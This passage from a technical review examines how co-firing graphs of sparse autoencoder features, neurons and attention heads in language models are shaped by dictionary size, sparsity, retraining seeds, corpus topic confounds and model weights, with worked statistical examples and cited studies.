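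Changing the dictionary size does not solve both problems, since absorption gets worse in wider SAEs and hedging gets worse in narrower ones. In SAEs with 128 to 65,536 features trained on Gemma 2 2B, hedging fell steeply as size increased but never reached zero. Matryoshka SAEs, which train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, reduce absorption but increase hedging. Tied SAEs, whose encoder and decoder share the same weights, eliminated absorption in the toy model, but those trained on Gemma 2 2B still showed similar patterns.

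### How many features are allowed to fire

The average number of features active per token (L0) affects what the features mean as well as how many edges the graph has.

A TopK SAE fixes this number, so whether a feature fires depends on how strong the others are. If K is 2 and three features would have strengths of 5, 4 and 3, the third does not fire, though it would on a token where the other two were weaker than it. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so 100 tokens share 100 × K places, and some tokens get more than others. After training, researchers replace this rule with a single threshold for all features. JumpReLU SAEs learn their thresholds, and a penalty in the training objective controls how high these go. With thresholds of 2, all three features in the example would fire, so three pairs would fire together instead of the one pair under TopK.

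In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested what happens when L0 is too low. Their toy model had five features, with an average of two active at a time. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 found all five, but with an L0 of 1.8, training moved the SAE away from the correct solution even though it had started there. Four of the features correlated with the fifth, and the SAE's versions of those four each took on part of the fifth's direction.

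A lower reconstruction error does not mean that an SAE has found the true features. In a larger toy model with 11 features active on average, an SAE limited to five active features learned the wrong ones, yet its error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true features under the same limit. The paper concludes that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

An SAE with too low an L0 mixes correlated features together, which offers another explanation for the lobes of Li, Michaud and colleagues. They found that features that fire together also have similar directions, and the mixing would create some of this similarity. For example, if two unrelated features both correlate with a third, and the SAE adds a quarter of the third's direction to each of theirs, their cosine similarity to the third rises from 0 to 0.24. Comparisons with shuffled labels or random directions would not reveal this,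 because neither null includes the SAE's mixing. Repeating the lobe test with SAEs of several L0 values would show how much the mixing contributes.

### What changes with dictionary size

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a large enough SAE would find the "right" features, meaning a unique and complete set of indivisible features.

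"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds a complete set of features by inserting features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed information. Others made it worse because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already had. The paper also tests whether features can be divided further by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. The second SAE split a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

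Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and large ones contain compounds, like the "red circle" feature in the previous section. Features can also split. In one Gemma Scope SAE, one feature responds to tokens starting with a capital L and another to tokens starting with a small l, so the graph has two smaller hubs where it could have had one.

Even independent features can acquire relationships this way. *Broken Latents* trained an eight-latent SAE on data with only four features, each active on a fifth of inputs. The SAE left two latents unused, learned one feature twice, and created a compound latent for two features that had occurred together by chance. The duplicates would fire on nearly the same inputs and get a very strong edge. The latents for the two features in the compound no longer fire together, which gives them a φ of about −0.19 instead of zero.

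In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case, with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions and a few features much more frequent than the rest. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them frequent ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. If 9% of the true features were recovered at random, fewer than 1% of feature pairs would have both members in the graph.

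These toy data may be unrealistic, and features in a language model are certainly not independent. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) provide larger artificial data sets with correlated and hierarchical features. They argue that an SAE that fails on data built to satisfy its assumptions is unlikely to work on a real model. Since the benchmark includes the true firings, researchers could compare an SAE's co-firing graph directly with the correct one.

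### Training the same dictionary twice

A simple test on a real model is to retrain an SAE from different random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Both SAEs had 32,768 features and saw the same text in the same order. They matched features between the two SAEs, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights, and counted a feature as shared if both methods gave it the same counterpart with cosine similarities of at least 0.7.

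Only 42% of the features were shared. For an SAE with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Even with nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of an average SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unshared features were still easy to interpret, so a clear meaning does not guarantee that a feature will reappear in another SAE.

An edge can reappear only if both of the features it connects reappear. If the two features were stable independently of each other, the rates above imply that both would reappear in 18% of pairs in Pythia and 9% in Llama. The share could be much higher in a real graph if its edges connect mainly stable features, or lower if they connect mainly unstable ones. To find out, researchers would need to match two dictionaries and count how many edges of one graph are also in the other.

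SAEs with a penalty on total activation were more stable than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that smaller SAEs of the first type shared over 90% of their features. This is encouraging for GPT-2 graphs built on such SAEs. Gemma Scope calls for more caution because Google started all of its SAEs from the same random seed, which may explain some of the similarity between the features of neighbouring layers.

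More training data also makes SAE features more consistent. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. Under a strict test, 2% of the features matched the reference after 5 million tokens of training and 29% after 50 million. Yet reconstruction was already close to the reference's at 5 million. Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct activations almost equally well and still give a graph almost entirely different nodes.

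The best defence of SAEs against these results is that the features may be unstable even though the space they span is stable. Any two directions in a plane that are not parallel can serve as its axes, and two SAEs may have learned different axes for the same space. Ghosh and colleagues cite two findings in support. Lan and colleagues found that the spaces spanned by SAE features are similar even across different language models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and that they fall into small groups, with the space each group spans recurring across seeds.

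If that is right, the instability is less serious for communities than for individual edges. Edges inside such a group would depend on which axes the SAE happened to learn, but the group as a whole could reappear after retraining. Researchers would then do better to use whole groups as nodes and to report which communities reappear.

### Features of untrained networks

A feature can be stable and easy to describe without reflecting anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on the same models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens activated the feature.

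The scores for trained and random networks were similar in many settings. They overlapped for the largest model, but in smaller models the random networks scored somewhat worse than the trained ones. A control that replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise scored near chance, so the method did not give high scores to everything.

The features were different, though. In random networks, most responded to one or a few specific tokens. One fired on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov". In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these still had a consistent meaning. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not rule out that SAEs find more in trained models. They conclude only that the average scores fail to show it.

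Random networks may give such good scores because text is already made of recurring parts, and random weights preserve them. An untrained model could therefore produce a co-firing graph with convincing topics. A feature for the token "tennis" and one for the token "racket" cannot fire on the same token, but they will often fire in the same 256-token block. The resulting community would have a sensible label but reflect only the text. A graph of SAE features therefore needs to be compared with one from an untrained model, as much as the coordinate graphs of Fernando and Guitchounts did. A later section covers the equivalent control for attention heads.

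Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. Working mainly with Gemma 2 2B, they froze either the decoder or the encoder at its random starting weights, or kept each decoder direction close to its starting point (cosine similarity of at least 0.8). They report that these baselines match fully trained SAEs on standard tests.

That is true mainly of the version whose features could move from their starting directions. It scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a trained SAE, and explained 79% of the variance, against 85%. With a fully frozen decoder or encoder, the variance explained dropped to about 60%. The limit on movement, a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the starting direction, is also loose. It lets a feature reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its starting point, so such features are far from random. The researchers call their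 results a criticism of current evaluation methods and not "a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

The frozen encoder is the most useful of these baselines for co-firing research because the encoder determines when a feature fires. About 30% of its features still had interpretability scores above 0.7. If a graph of frozen-encoder features has the same hubs and communities as a graph of trained features, that structure does not depend on the SAE having found the right units.

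### Using neurons instead

Neurons avoid many of these problems because they are part of the model, so they do not change with the seed or size of a dictionary. Researchers turned away from them because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, but that judgement was disputed in late 2026.

In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition. In the best-known example, an image model seemed to store a car detector across a set of dog neurons for later layers to read out. Cammarata, who helped find this example, now says that nothing reads out that combination.

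He treats the positive and negative activations of a neuron separately and calls them its two poles. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. He warns that these numbers depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. A low firing threshold would connect it to neurons for many kinds of old technology, while a high one would connect it to almost none.

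*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to only a few of many small MLPs, the "experts". Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss, or prediction error, by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that clearly dominated. A language model given a written description of a neuron could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. However, the test used random text for comparison, which made it easier than telling apart passages on similar subjects.

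These results make neurons more plausible as nodes, but they come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post from a pseudonymous account, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on every token if the loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of models without mixture-of-experts layers, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose about twentyfold.

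| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Pairs these form on one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 98 million to 41 billion |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 480 million to 17 billion |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 1 billion to 5.5 billion |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 7.3 billion to 14 billion |

These numbers show that it is hard to keep a co-firing graph of neurons sparse without losing activity the model needs. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about a fifth of its neurons on each token, and at that firing rate even independent neurons would pass a Jaccard cut-off of 0.1. The numbers do not show that individual neurons are hard to interpret, so they do not contradict Cammarata's 90%.

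In the post, inneratom-ai also questions how much of the neurons' selectivity comes from the neurons themselves rather than from how the router groups tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons in the experts looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, neurons looked almost as selective. The post does not report this test for the model Goodfire used, and notes that that model's router depends much less on which token it receives.

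Routing can also create edges, as in the earlier example of two units that fire only on code. If an expert receives 5% of all tokens and each of its neurons fires independently on a fifth of those, every pair has a φ of 0.19 over the whole text. A community algorithm could then return the experts as its groups, unless researchers calculate the chance count for each expert from only the tokens that reach it.

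## How much of the graph comes from the text

Text can create edges in the same way as a router, because it is already sorted into kinds such as football reports, recipes and contracts. Two units that respond to the same kind of text will tend to fire together whether or not the model connects them, which is the shared-input confound.

A single word in the text can be enough to create an edge between two features. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* mentions an edge between a feature for "yellow" and one for "national parks". Most of the text in which both features fire is about Yellowstone.

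### Goals and referees

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 paragraphs, 5,000 are football reports. A "goal" feature fires in 40% of the football paragraphs and 1% of the others, and a "referee" feature fires in 30% and 0.1%. Within each kind of text, the two features fire independently, and nothing in the model links them.

| Text | Paragraphs | "Goal" fires | "Referee" fires | Both fire | Chance count |
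|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 5,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 600 | 600 |
| Everything else | 95,000 | 950 | 95 | 1 | 1 |
| All text | 100,000 | 2,950 | 1,595 | 601 | 47 |

Across all the text, the features fire together about 13 times as often as they would by chance, with a φ of 0.26 and a z-score of 83. But φ is zero when measured separately within the football text and within the rest of the text.

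In general, the covariance of two units over a whole corpus is the average covariance within topics plus the covariance between the topics' averages. With two topics, the second part is

p(1 − p)(g₁ − g₀)(r₁ − r₀)

where *p* is football's share of the corpus, *g* and *r* are the firing rates of the two features, and 1 and 0 stand for football and everything else. Here it comes to 0.0055, which is the entire covariance. The edge therefore depends on how much football the researchers happened to include. If football made up 0.1% of the text, φ would be 0.03, and in a corpus of nothing but football it would be zero, all with the same model.

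Now suppose the model does link the features, so that they fire together in 720 football paragraphs instead of 600, while each feature still fires in the same total number of paragraphs. Within the football paragraphs, φ rises from zero to 0.11. Over the whole corpus it rises only from 0.26 to 0.32, so most of the edge would still come from the text.

Even the 0.11 does not prove a link. Suppose half of the football paragraphs are match reports, where "goal" fires 56% of the time and "referee" 45%, and the other half are transfer news, where the rates are 24% and 15%. If the features fire independently within each half, they again fire together in 720 paragraphs. Splitting the text by topic removes only the associations that the chosen topics capture.

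### Word counts as a baseline

Researchers can measure what the text contributes by building a second graph from the words alone, with the same counting rules, thresholds and community algorithm, and comparing it with the original. To match the original closely, they can replace each feature with the words it fires on most. This works well for a "referee" feature and badly for one that depends on context, such as a sarcasm feature.

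The textbook study, which needed this baseline, took SAE features from layers 20 and 21 of a Gemma model, kept those relevant to biology, and linked features that occurred in the same sentences, using Jaccard similarity. It then assigned each feature to the chapter where that feature was most prominent. In the sentence graph, 87% of the edge weight linked features assigned to the same chapter. The share was 81% when co-occurrence was counted over whole paragraphs and 23% over whole chapters.

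They did not report a word-count graph, a shuffled graph or a chance level for these figures. They argue that recovering the chapters is a real test because biology chapters share so much vocabulary, but finding topic boundaries from vocabulary is an old and well-studied task. *Bayesian Unsupervised Topic Segmentation* (Eisenstein and Barzilay, 2008) describes systems that rely only on the fact that a passage on one topic tends to use a consistent set of words. *Hierarchical Text Segmentation from Multi-Scale Lexical Cohesion* (Eisenstein, 2009) extended the approach to topics nested inside larger topics, as subchapters are within chapters. A graph of the textbook's words would probably recover much of the same structure.

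The choice of features also helped shape the graph. The researchers acknowledge that their shortlist favoured features concentrated in particular chapters or subchapters, although they did not use chapter labels to draw or cluster the graph. Two features that each appear in only one chapter can share a sentence only if they appear in the same chapter. A fair baseline would filter the book's words in the same way, including the comparison with a history textbook and a geology textbook, before building a graph from them.

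Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, ran a text-only baseline, though for a different kind of graph. For each of 2,048 SAE features in GPT-2 small, they built a graph of the tokens that appear near its strong activations, then clustered features whose graphs had similar shapes. They scored the clusters by purity, the share of features whose label matches the most common label in their cluster. The labels recorded whether a feature's tokens were mostly letters, digits or symbols. Clustering by graph shape scored 0.760, lower than the 0.854 for clustering by plain token counts.

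The token counts had an advantage because the labels came from the same tokens. But the graphs also did poorly compared with simply putting all the features in one cluster. Clustering by the features' directions scored 0.754, and "symbolic" was the most common label in every cluster, so 75.4% of the features were symbolic and a single cluster would have scored 0.754 too. The graphs did isolate one group of mostly alphabetic features that clustering by direction missed, but token counts separated such features more cleanly.

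There is also a theoretical argument that SAE features describe text. Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, start from a model in which each document's vector is the sum of many small contributions from topics, plus noise. Finding the most probable mixture of topics for a given vector then means minimising

‖D − Wa‖² / 2σ² + β Σ a

where *D* is the vector, the columns of *W* are topic directions, *a* holds the topic strengths, σ² is the noise variance, and β sets the cost of using more topics. This is the objective of an SAE with a sparsity penalty. Girrbach and Akata conclude that features are themes in the data rather than directions for steering a model.

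If they are right, a community of features is just a broader theme. But their derivation assumes that topics contribute independently, so it does not predict which features will fire together. A feature that tracks a theme can still affect what the model does next.

### Conditioning on tokens and topics

The other methods keep the model and try to remove the text's share of each edge. Each method relies on an assumption that is hard to check.

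| Method | What it assumes | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on token | the token itself says nothing about the model's own links | the model computes something from that token |
| Conditioning on topic | the labels are accurate, detailed and independent of the units | subtopics leave false edges |
| Partial correlation | the common cause is measured well and acts linearly | measurement errors leave false edges |
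| Conditional-dependence graph | the common cause is among the units | near-duplicate units hide each other's edges |
| Second corpus | the units fire there, but the old association is absent | both corpora share the association |

Conditioning on the token suits graphs that count co-firing over single tokens. For each token in the vocabulary, researchers calculate how often two nodes would fire together by chance, then add up these counts. The edge between "yellow" and "national parks" would then lose the part that comes from Yellowstone. But the model may have learned to connect that name with parks, and conditioning on the token would remove that connection from the graph too.

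For graphs that count over paragraphs or longer blocks, the topic matters more. The topic labels must not come from the units in the graph. Suppose two unrelated features each fire in 10% of 100,000 paragraphs, and a classifier labels a paragraph "football" whenever at least one of them fires. It labels 19,000 paragraphs, and both features fire in 1,000 of these. Among the labelled paragraphs, φ is −0.90, a strong negative association created by the labelling.

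Partial correlation, which Li, Han and colleagues use to correct for the residual stream, can also correct for a measured topic. If A and B are the units and T is the topic, it is

r_AB·T = (r_AB − r_AT·r_BT) / √((1 − r_AT²)(1 − r_BT²))

In the football example without a link, the features correlate with the topic at 0.50 and 0.52. The product of these correlations is 0.26, which equals the features' correlation with each other, so the partial correlation is zero. If the topic labels correlate at only 0.8 with the true topic, and their errors are unrelated to the features, the partial correlation rises to 0.11. With perfect labels and the real link described above, it would be 0.08. Slightly inaccurate labels can therefore make unlinked features appear more strongly linked than features with a real link.

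### Conditional-dependence graphs

Instead of choosing one common cause, researchers can condition on many other units at once. An edge in the resulting graph means that one unit helps to predict another even when the other units are known. A common way to build such a graph is to predict each unit from the rest by choosing weights β that minimise

Σ (x_i − Σ_j β_j·x_j)² + λ Σ_j |β_j|

where the outer sum in the first part runs over the observations. The penalty λ, known as the LASSO, pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. Units with non-zero weights become neighbours.

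If the SAE has a "football" feature, it can predict "referee" well enough that the edge between "referee" and "goal" weakens or disappears. Without such a feature, the edge stays. Absorption complicates this, because a "football" feature that doesn't fire on goals is a poor measure of whether the text is about football.

One researcher applied this method to an SAE with 131,000 features in layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B. For each feature, the researcher shortlisted the features that correlated most with it and ran the regression, then kept an edge between two features only if each one's regression selected the other. The researcher repeated this on 30 random samples of web text from FineWeb and on shuffled versions of the data. About 57,000 edges appeared in at least two samples, compared with about 2,000 expected from the shuffled data. Only 302 edges appeared in all 30 samples.

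Many of the smallest groups among those 302 edges consisted of near-duplicate features with similar directions. The slightly larger separate groups mostly concerned grammar, such as possessive pronouns, forms of "to be", and "has been" with the words that follow it. Across all the stable edges, edge strength was only weakly related to the cosine similarity between the two features' directions.

The weak relation to cosine similarity suggests that the graph is more than a list of duplicated features, but it does not show that the modules are part of how the model works. Shuffling removes every association, including those in the text, so it only rules out chance. All the samples also came from the same source. The method may have removed much of the influence of topic but left that of grammar, which is also a property of the text. "Has been", for example, is a common phrase in English whatever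 the model does with it.

A zero weight means full conditional independence only under special conditions, such as normally distributed data. SAE activations are mostly zeros, so they are not normally distributed. The shortlist also excludes pairs that become associated only after conditioning. The researcher presents the work as a proof of concept and describes the graph as a refinement of the correlations, not as a separate discovery.

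### Changing the corpus

A different corpus can change even what a unit appears to mean. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an older Google language model. They took the ten sentences from each of several text collections that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages described historical events with their dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

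Bolukbasi and colleagues examined 25 neurons across four collections of sentences and found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. Random directions in the activation space produced clear patterns 82% of the time and neurons 80%, compared with 14% for random sets of sentences. Each collection occupied its own region of the activation space, and sentences close together there tended to be similar, so the most extreme sentences in almost any direction will have something in common. Like a clear pattern for a neuron, a sensible label for a community in a co-firing graph is weak evidence of internal organisation, and it may not fit a different corpus.

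They recommend testing every interpretation on several data sets. For co-firing graphs, the result can be hard to interpret whether an edge vanishes or persists in a second corpus. If an edge between "goal" and "referee" vanishes in a corpus of contracts, we learn little, because both features may fire too rarely there. An edge that persists may reflect something both corpora share, such as grammar.

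The method can also be too insensitive to detect a change in the text. When Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues repeated their clustering on generated Python code, the clusters barely changed, with an agreement of 0.94, where 1 is identical. But their main corpus already contained Python, and their method compares how often tokens occur together without regard to which tokens they are, so quite different text could produce similar clusters.

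A better test is to write text that breaks the association, such as football paragraphs that mention goals but no officials, and paragraphs about the referees of scientific journals. If the "referee" feature still becomes active in a football paragraph without a referee, some of the connection must come from the model rather than the words on the page.

### Grouping by input or by effect

Co-firing groups units by what activates them, but units that work together should also have related effects. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested whether grouping units by their effects gives similar clusters. They trained 249 small networks to recognise handwritten digits and clustered the units in each hidden layer using eight measures of similarity. Four "upstream" measures, including covariance, compared how units respond to inputs. Four "downstream" measures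 compared how changes in the units affect the output or the error.

The upstream measures mostly agreed with each other about which units belong together, and so did the downstream measures. But the upstream measures agreed little with the downstream ones, although the researchers had expected all eight to give similar results. The same division appeared in 500 untrained networks, and training narrowed it only slightly.

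Co-firing is an upstream measure, so its communities may be poor guides to which units act together on a language model's output. But the evidence comes from networks with 64 units per hidden layer, and Lange and colleagues note that digit recognition may not have a meaningful modular solution. If it doesn't, two ways of finding modules could give different results because there were no modules to find.

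Kendiukhov's study of transformers trained on gene activity raises a related problem. Genes play the role of words in these models, and genes that are active in the same cells are "co-expressed", as words can occur in the same documents. Co-expression differs from regulation, in which one gene changes the activity of another.

In one cell line, attention predicted the effects of suppressing a gene no better than simple correlation between the genes' activity did. Both had an AUROC of about 0.70. Kendiukhov then applied several controls:

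- A predictor that used only properties of single genes, such as their average activity and variance, scored 0.895. Adding attention changed this by −0.0004.
- After matching affected genes with unaffected ones that had similar properties, attention scored 0.609 but still added nothing to the single-gene predictor.
- Against a database of known regulatory pairs, the degree-preserving null scored 0.63 for attention in this cell line.
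- Removing what gene activity alone could predict cost attention about 76% of its above-chance score against the same database. Correlation lost about 9%.
- Switching off the 50 heads that best matched known regulation had no significant effect on the prediction of which genes change. Switching off 20 random heads lowered the score slightly but significantly.

In a second cell line, attention scored 0.748 and correlation scored 0.658. But adding attention to the single-gene predictor, which scored 0.942, improved it by only 0.0001. Without the controls, attention's higher score than correlation could have been mistaken for evidence that attention captures regulation.

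The comparison with co-firing graphs has limits. Attention scores connect inputs rather than units inside the model. Kendiukhov also had no positive control to show that the method could recover known causal pairs, so some negative results may reflect weak tests. The most important difference is that regulation happens in the cell, not in the model. If the model makes its predictions from co-expression, attention that follows co-expression accurately reflects how the model works. The audit is therefore stronger evidence against inferring biology from a model's attention than against inferring the model's own mechanisms from its activity.

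The controls apply to other studies better than the conclusion does. Researchers who use co-firing to predict the effect of removing a pair of units should first check how well each unit's firing rate and average strength predict that effect.

### Text statistics as the model's organisation

A good reply to much of this section is that a language model's internal organisation has to come largely from the statistics of text, because it is trained to predict text. If its features are arranged by what occurs together in text, then the model is organised that way, and subtracting the arrangement as a confound makes little sense.

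*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows why such an arrangement can be useful. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues trained a small network to compress and then rebuild a record of which words, out of 10,000, appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia text. When the network had only 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when training penalised large weights.

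With more words than dimensions, the words' directions must overlap, so each active word also slightly activates others. This overlap helps when two words often occur together, since "December" then partly rebuilds "Christmas", although the usual theory treats it as noise. In the idealised case, a solution that uses these overlaps needs squared weights that add up to about 200, the number of dimensions, while one that keeps every word at full strength and filters out the overlap needs about 10,000, the number of words.

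This gives a simple explanation for the finding by Li, Michaud and colleagues that features that fire together have similar directions. A model may have learned to place "goal" and "referee" close together because football reports contain both, and may use the overlap when it predicts the next word. Conditioning on football would still delete the edge between them.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, provide an even clearer case. Language models represent the twelve months as a ring, in the right order. The researchers derive the ring from how often words occur together, using a model in which each word is more common at some times of year:

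P(i, j) = P(i)·P(j)·[1 + K(t_i − t_j)]

Here P(i, j) is how often words *i* and *j* occur together, t_i and t_j are the times of year they are most associated with, and K depends only on the gap between those times. The formula rests on the assumption that the words occur independently at any given time of year. It has the same structure as the football example, with the season as the topic.

The ring appeared in word vectors trained on Wikipedia as well as in large language models. It remained in the word vectors even after Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months, because many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", also carry information about the season.

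In their model, conditioning on the season would remove every association between these words, so the conditional graph would have no edges. But the ring is real, and Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that language models use such circular structures to calculate, for example, which month comes five months after November. An empty conditional graph can therefore miss structure that a language model uses in its computations.

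The reply is right about models, but it does not show that an ordinary co-firing graph reveals a model's organisation. Text statistics affect that graph both through what the model learned in training and through the text that researchers later run through it, and only what the model learned is part of its organisation. Fernando and Guitchounts found communities in an untrained model, so a graph can have communities without any learning. The ring is better evidence, because researchers can look for it by examining one month at a time, in text where no two months occur together. The equivalent for "goal" and "referee" would be to check whether the trained model's directions and weights connect them, which a count of joint firings cannot show.

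## Comparing co-firing with the model's weights

If an edge means that one unit drives another, the model's weights must contain a path between them. The weights don't depend on the text researchers run through the model, so comparing them with a co-firing graph can reveal edges that come only from the choice of text. But weights can also be misleading, because a large weight between two units doesn't guarantee that the model ever uses it.

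### Wiring and activity between attention heads

An attention head determines where to attend by matching a query from the current token with keys from that token and earlier ones. It then copies information, called values, from the tokens it attends to. An earlier head can therefore influence a later one by changing its queries, keys or values.

In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues measure all three paths from the weights. For an earlier head A and a later head B, they define structural connectivity as

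SC(A → B) = ‖OV_A · QK_B‖ + ‖OV_A · QK_Bᵀ‖ + ‖OV_A · OV_B‖

where OV is the matrix that turns what a head reads into what it writes, and QK is the matrix that scores matches between queries and keys. The terms are for queries, keys and values, in that order. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is large when A writes strongly in directions that B reads.

Functional connectivity is the correlation between the lengths of the vectors that two heads write. The partial version corrects for the length of the residual stream, which has a layer index of 0 in the paper's formula. If that index refers to the stream before the first layer, the correction does not account for anything that heads and neurons add later, which is much of what heads in later layers have in common. The partial correlations are still strong within layers, and the researchers attribute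 this to the shared stream.

The researchers first tested whether co-firing reflected a known feature of the architecture. In Llama-3.1-8B, each layer's 32 heads form eight groups of four, and the heads in a group share their key and value weights. Before collecting any data, they predicted that heads in the same group would be more strongly correlated than heads from different groups in the same layer. On 50,000 tokens, the average size of the correlation was 0.360 within groups and 0.176 between them.

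Co-firing can therefore reveal how a model is built. But heads in the same layer cannot affect each other, so these edges must come from the shared weights and shared input. Four heads that average the same values will tend to output longer vectors wherever those values are large, and this would probably happen in an untrained Llama too. Li, Han and colleagues report an untrained control for GPT-2 small but not for Llama.

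The communities in Llama's graph only partly matched the groups. On average, about 3.2 of a group's four heads (79.5%) were in the same community, compared with 2.7 (68.5%) after shuffling the heads within each layer. The baseline is high because four heads split at random between two equally large communities would, on average, have about 68% in the same one.

### Recovering a known circuit

The second test used a circuit of 26 attention heads that other researchers had already traced in GPT-2 small. The circuit completes sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Its heads have seven roles. For example, duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already occurred, inhibition heads pass on a signal to ignore that name, and mover heads copy the remaining one. Researchers found these roles by changing the heads' activity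 and measuring the effect on the prediction.

Li, Han and colleagues ran 100,000 tokens of ordinary text through the model, found communities in the head graph, and checked whether heads with the same role were in the same community. They used two scores. Normalised mutual information is 0 if a head's community doesn't help predict its role, and 1 if communities and roles match exactly. Purity is the share of heads that are in the most common community for their role.

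| Score | Ordinary correlation | Partial correlation | Untrained GPT-2 | Shuffled roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised mutual information | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.05 | about 0.17 |
| Purity | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.70 | about 0.66 |

Purity is weaker evidence than mutual information, because a single community containing every head would score a perfect 1. However, the chance level of mutual information is well above zero, because there are seven roles for only 26 heads. The shuffled roles, which score 0.17, are a better baseline than the untrained model, which probably scores lower because it has fewer or less even communities. Measured from 0.17, the partial correlations get about a quarter of the way to a perfect match, which is modest but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002).

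A head's layer could explain much of it. The four inhibition heads are all in layers 7 and 8, so an algorithm that grouped heads from neighbouring layers could put them together without detecting their role. Correlations are also strongest within layers, which makes such a grouping likely. The shuffle moves roles freely between layers, so it doesn't test this explanation. A better test would compare the communities with a grouping by layer alone, or swap roles only between heads in nearby layers.

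The untrained control is more useful for testing whether communities of heads require training. Fernando and Guitchounts found communities among the residual stream coordinates of an untrained model. But for the heads of GPT-2 small, modularity under partial correlation was 0.176 with trained weights and 0.008 with random weights on the same text. The text and the architecture therefore cannot produce these communities without learned weights. The learned weights could, however, produce them merely by making several heads sensitive to the same kind of text.

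### Why wiring and activity barely match overall

If heads mostly co-fired because one drives the other, pairs with high structural connectivity (strong wiring in the weights) should also have high functional connectivity (correlated activity). Li, Han and colleagues tested this with κ, the correlation between the two measures across all pairs of an earlier and a later head. κ was 0.075 in Llama-3.1-8B, −0.03 in GPT-2 small and 0.00 in Pythia-160M. Even in Llama, structural connectivity accounts for only about 0.6% of the variation in functional connectivity.

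The match is better in some layers than in others. In Llama, κ falls from 0.173 in the first third of the layers to 0.011 in the last third. In Pythia-160M it falls further, from 0.40 to −0.07, but in GPT-2 small it is 0.20 in both the middle and last thirds. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M have the same number of layers and heads, so the difference between them must come from other design choices, such as how they encode position, or from training.

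The overall κ can be near zero despite these figures because most pairs have members in different thirds. In a 12-layer model, only 18 of the 66 combinations of two layers fall within a single third. Pairs in different thirds are also farther apart on average, so κ over the whole model can reflect general trends with depth. For example, if weights grow larger in later layers while correlations weaken with distance, κ falls even if the best-connected pairs at each distance are also the most correlated. Calculating κ separately for each combination of layers would avoid this.

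The researchers respond to the weak match by pointing out that structural connectivity measures what one head could pass to another, not what it actually passes when the model processes real text. This is correct, but it applies to any weight-based measure. Their particular measures also have three problems that could hide a real match.

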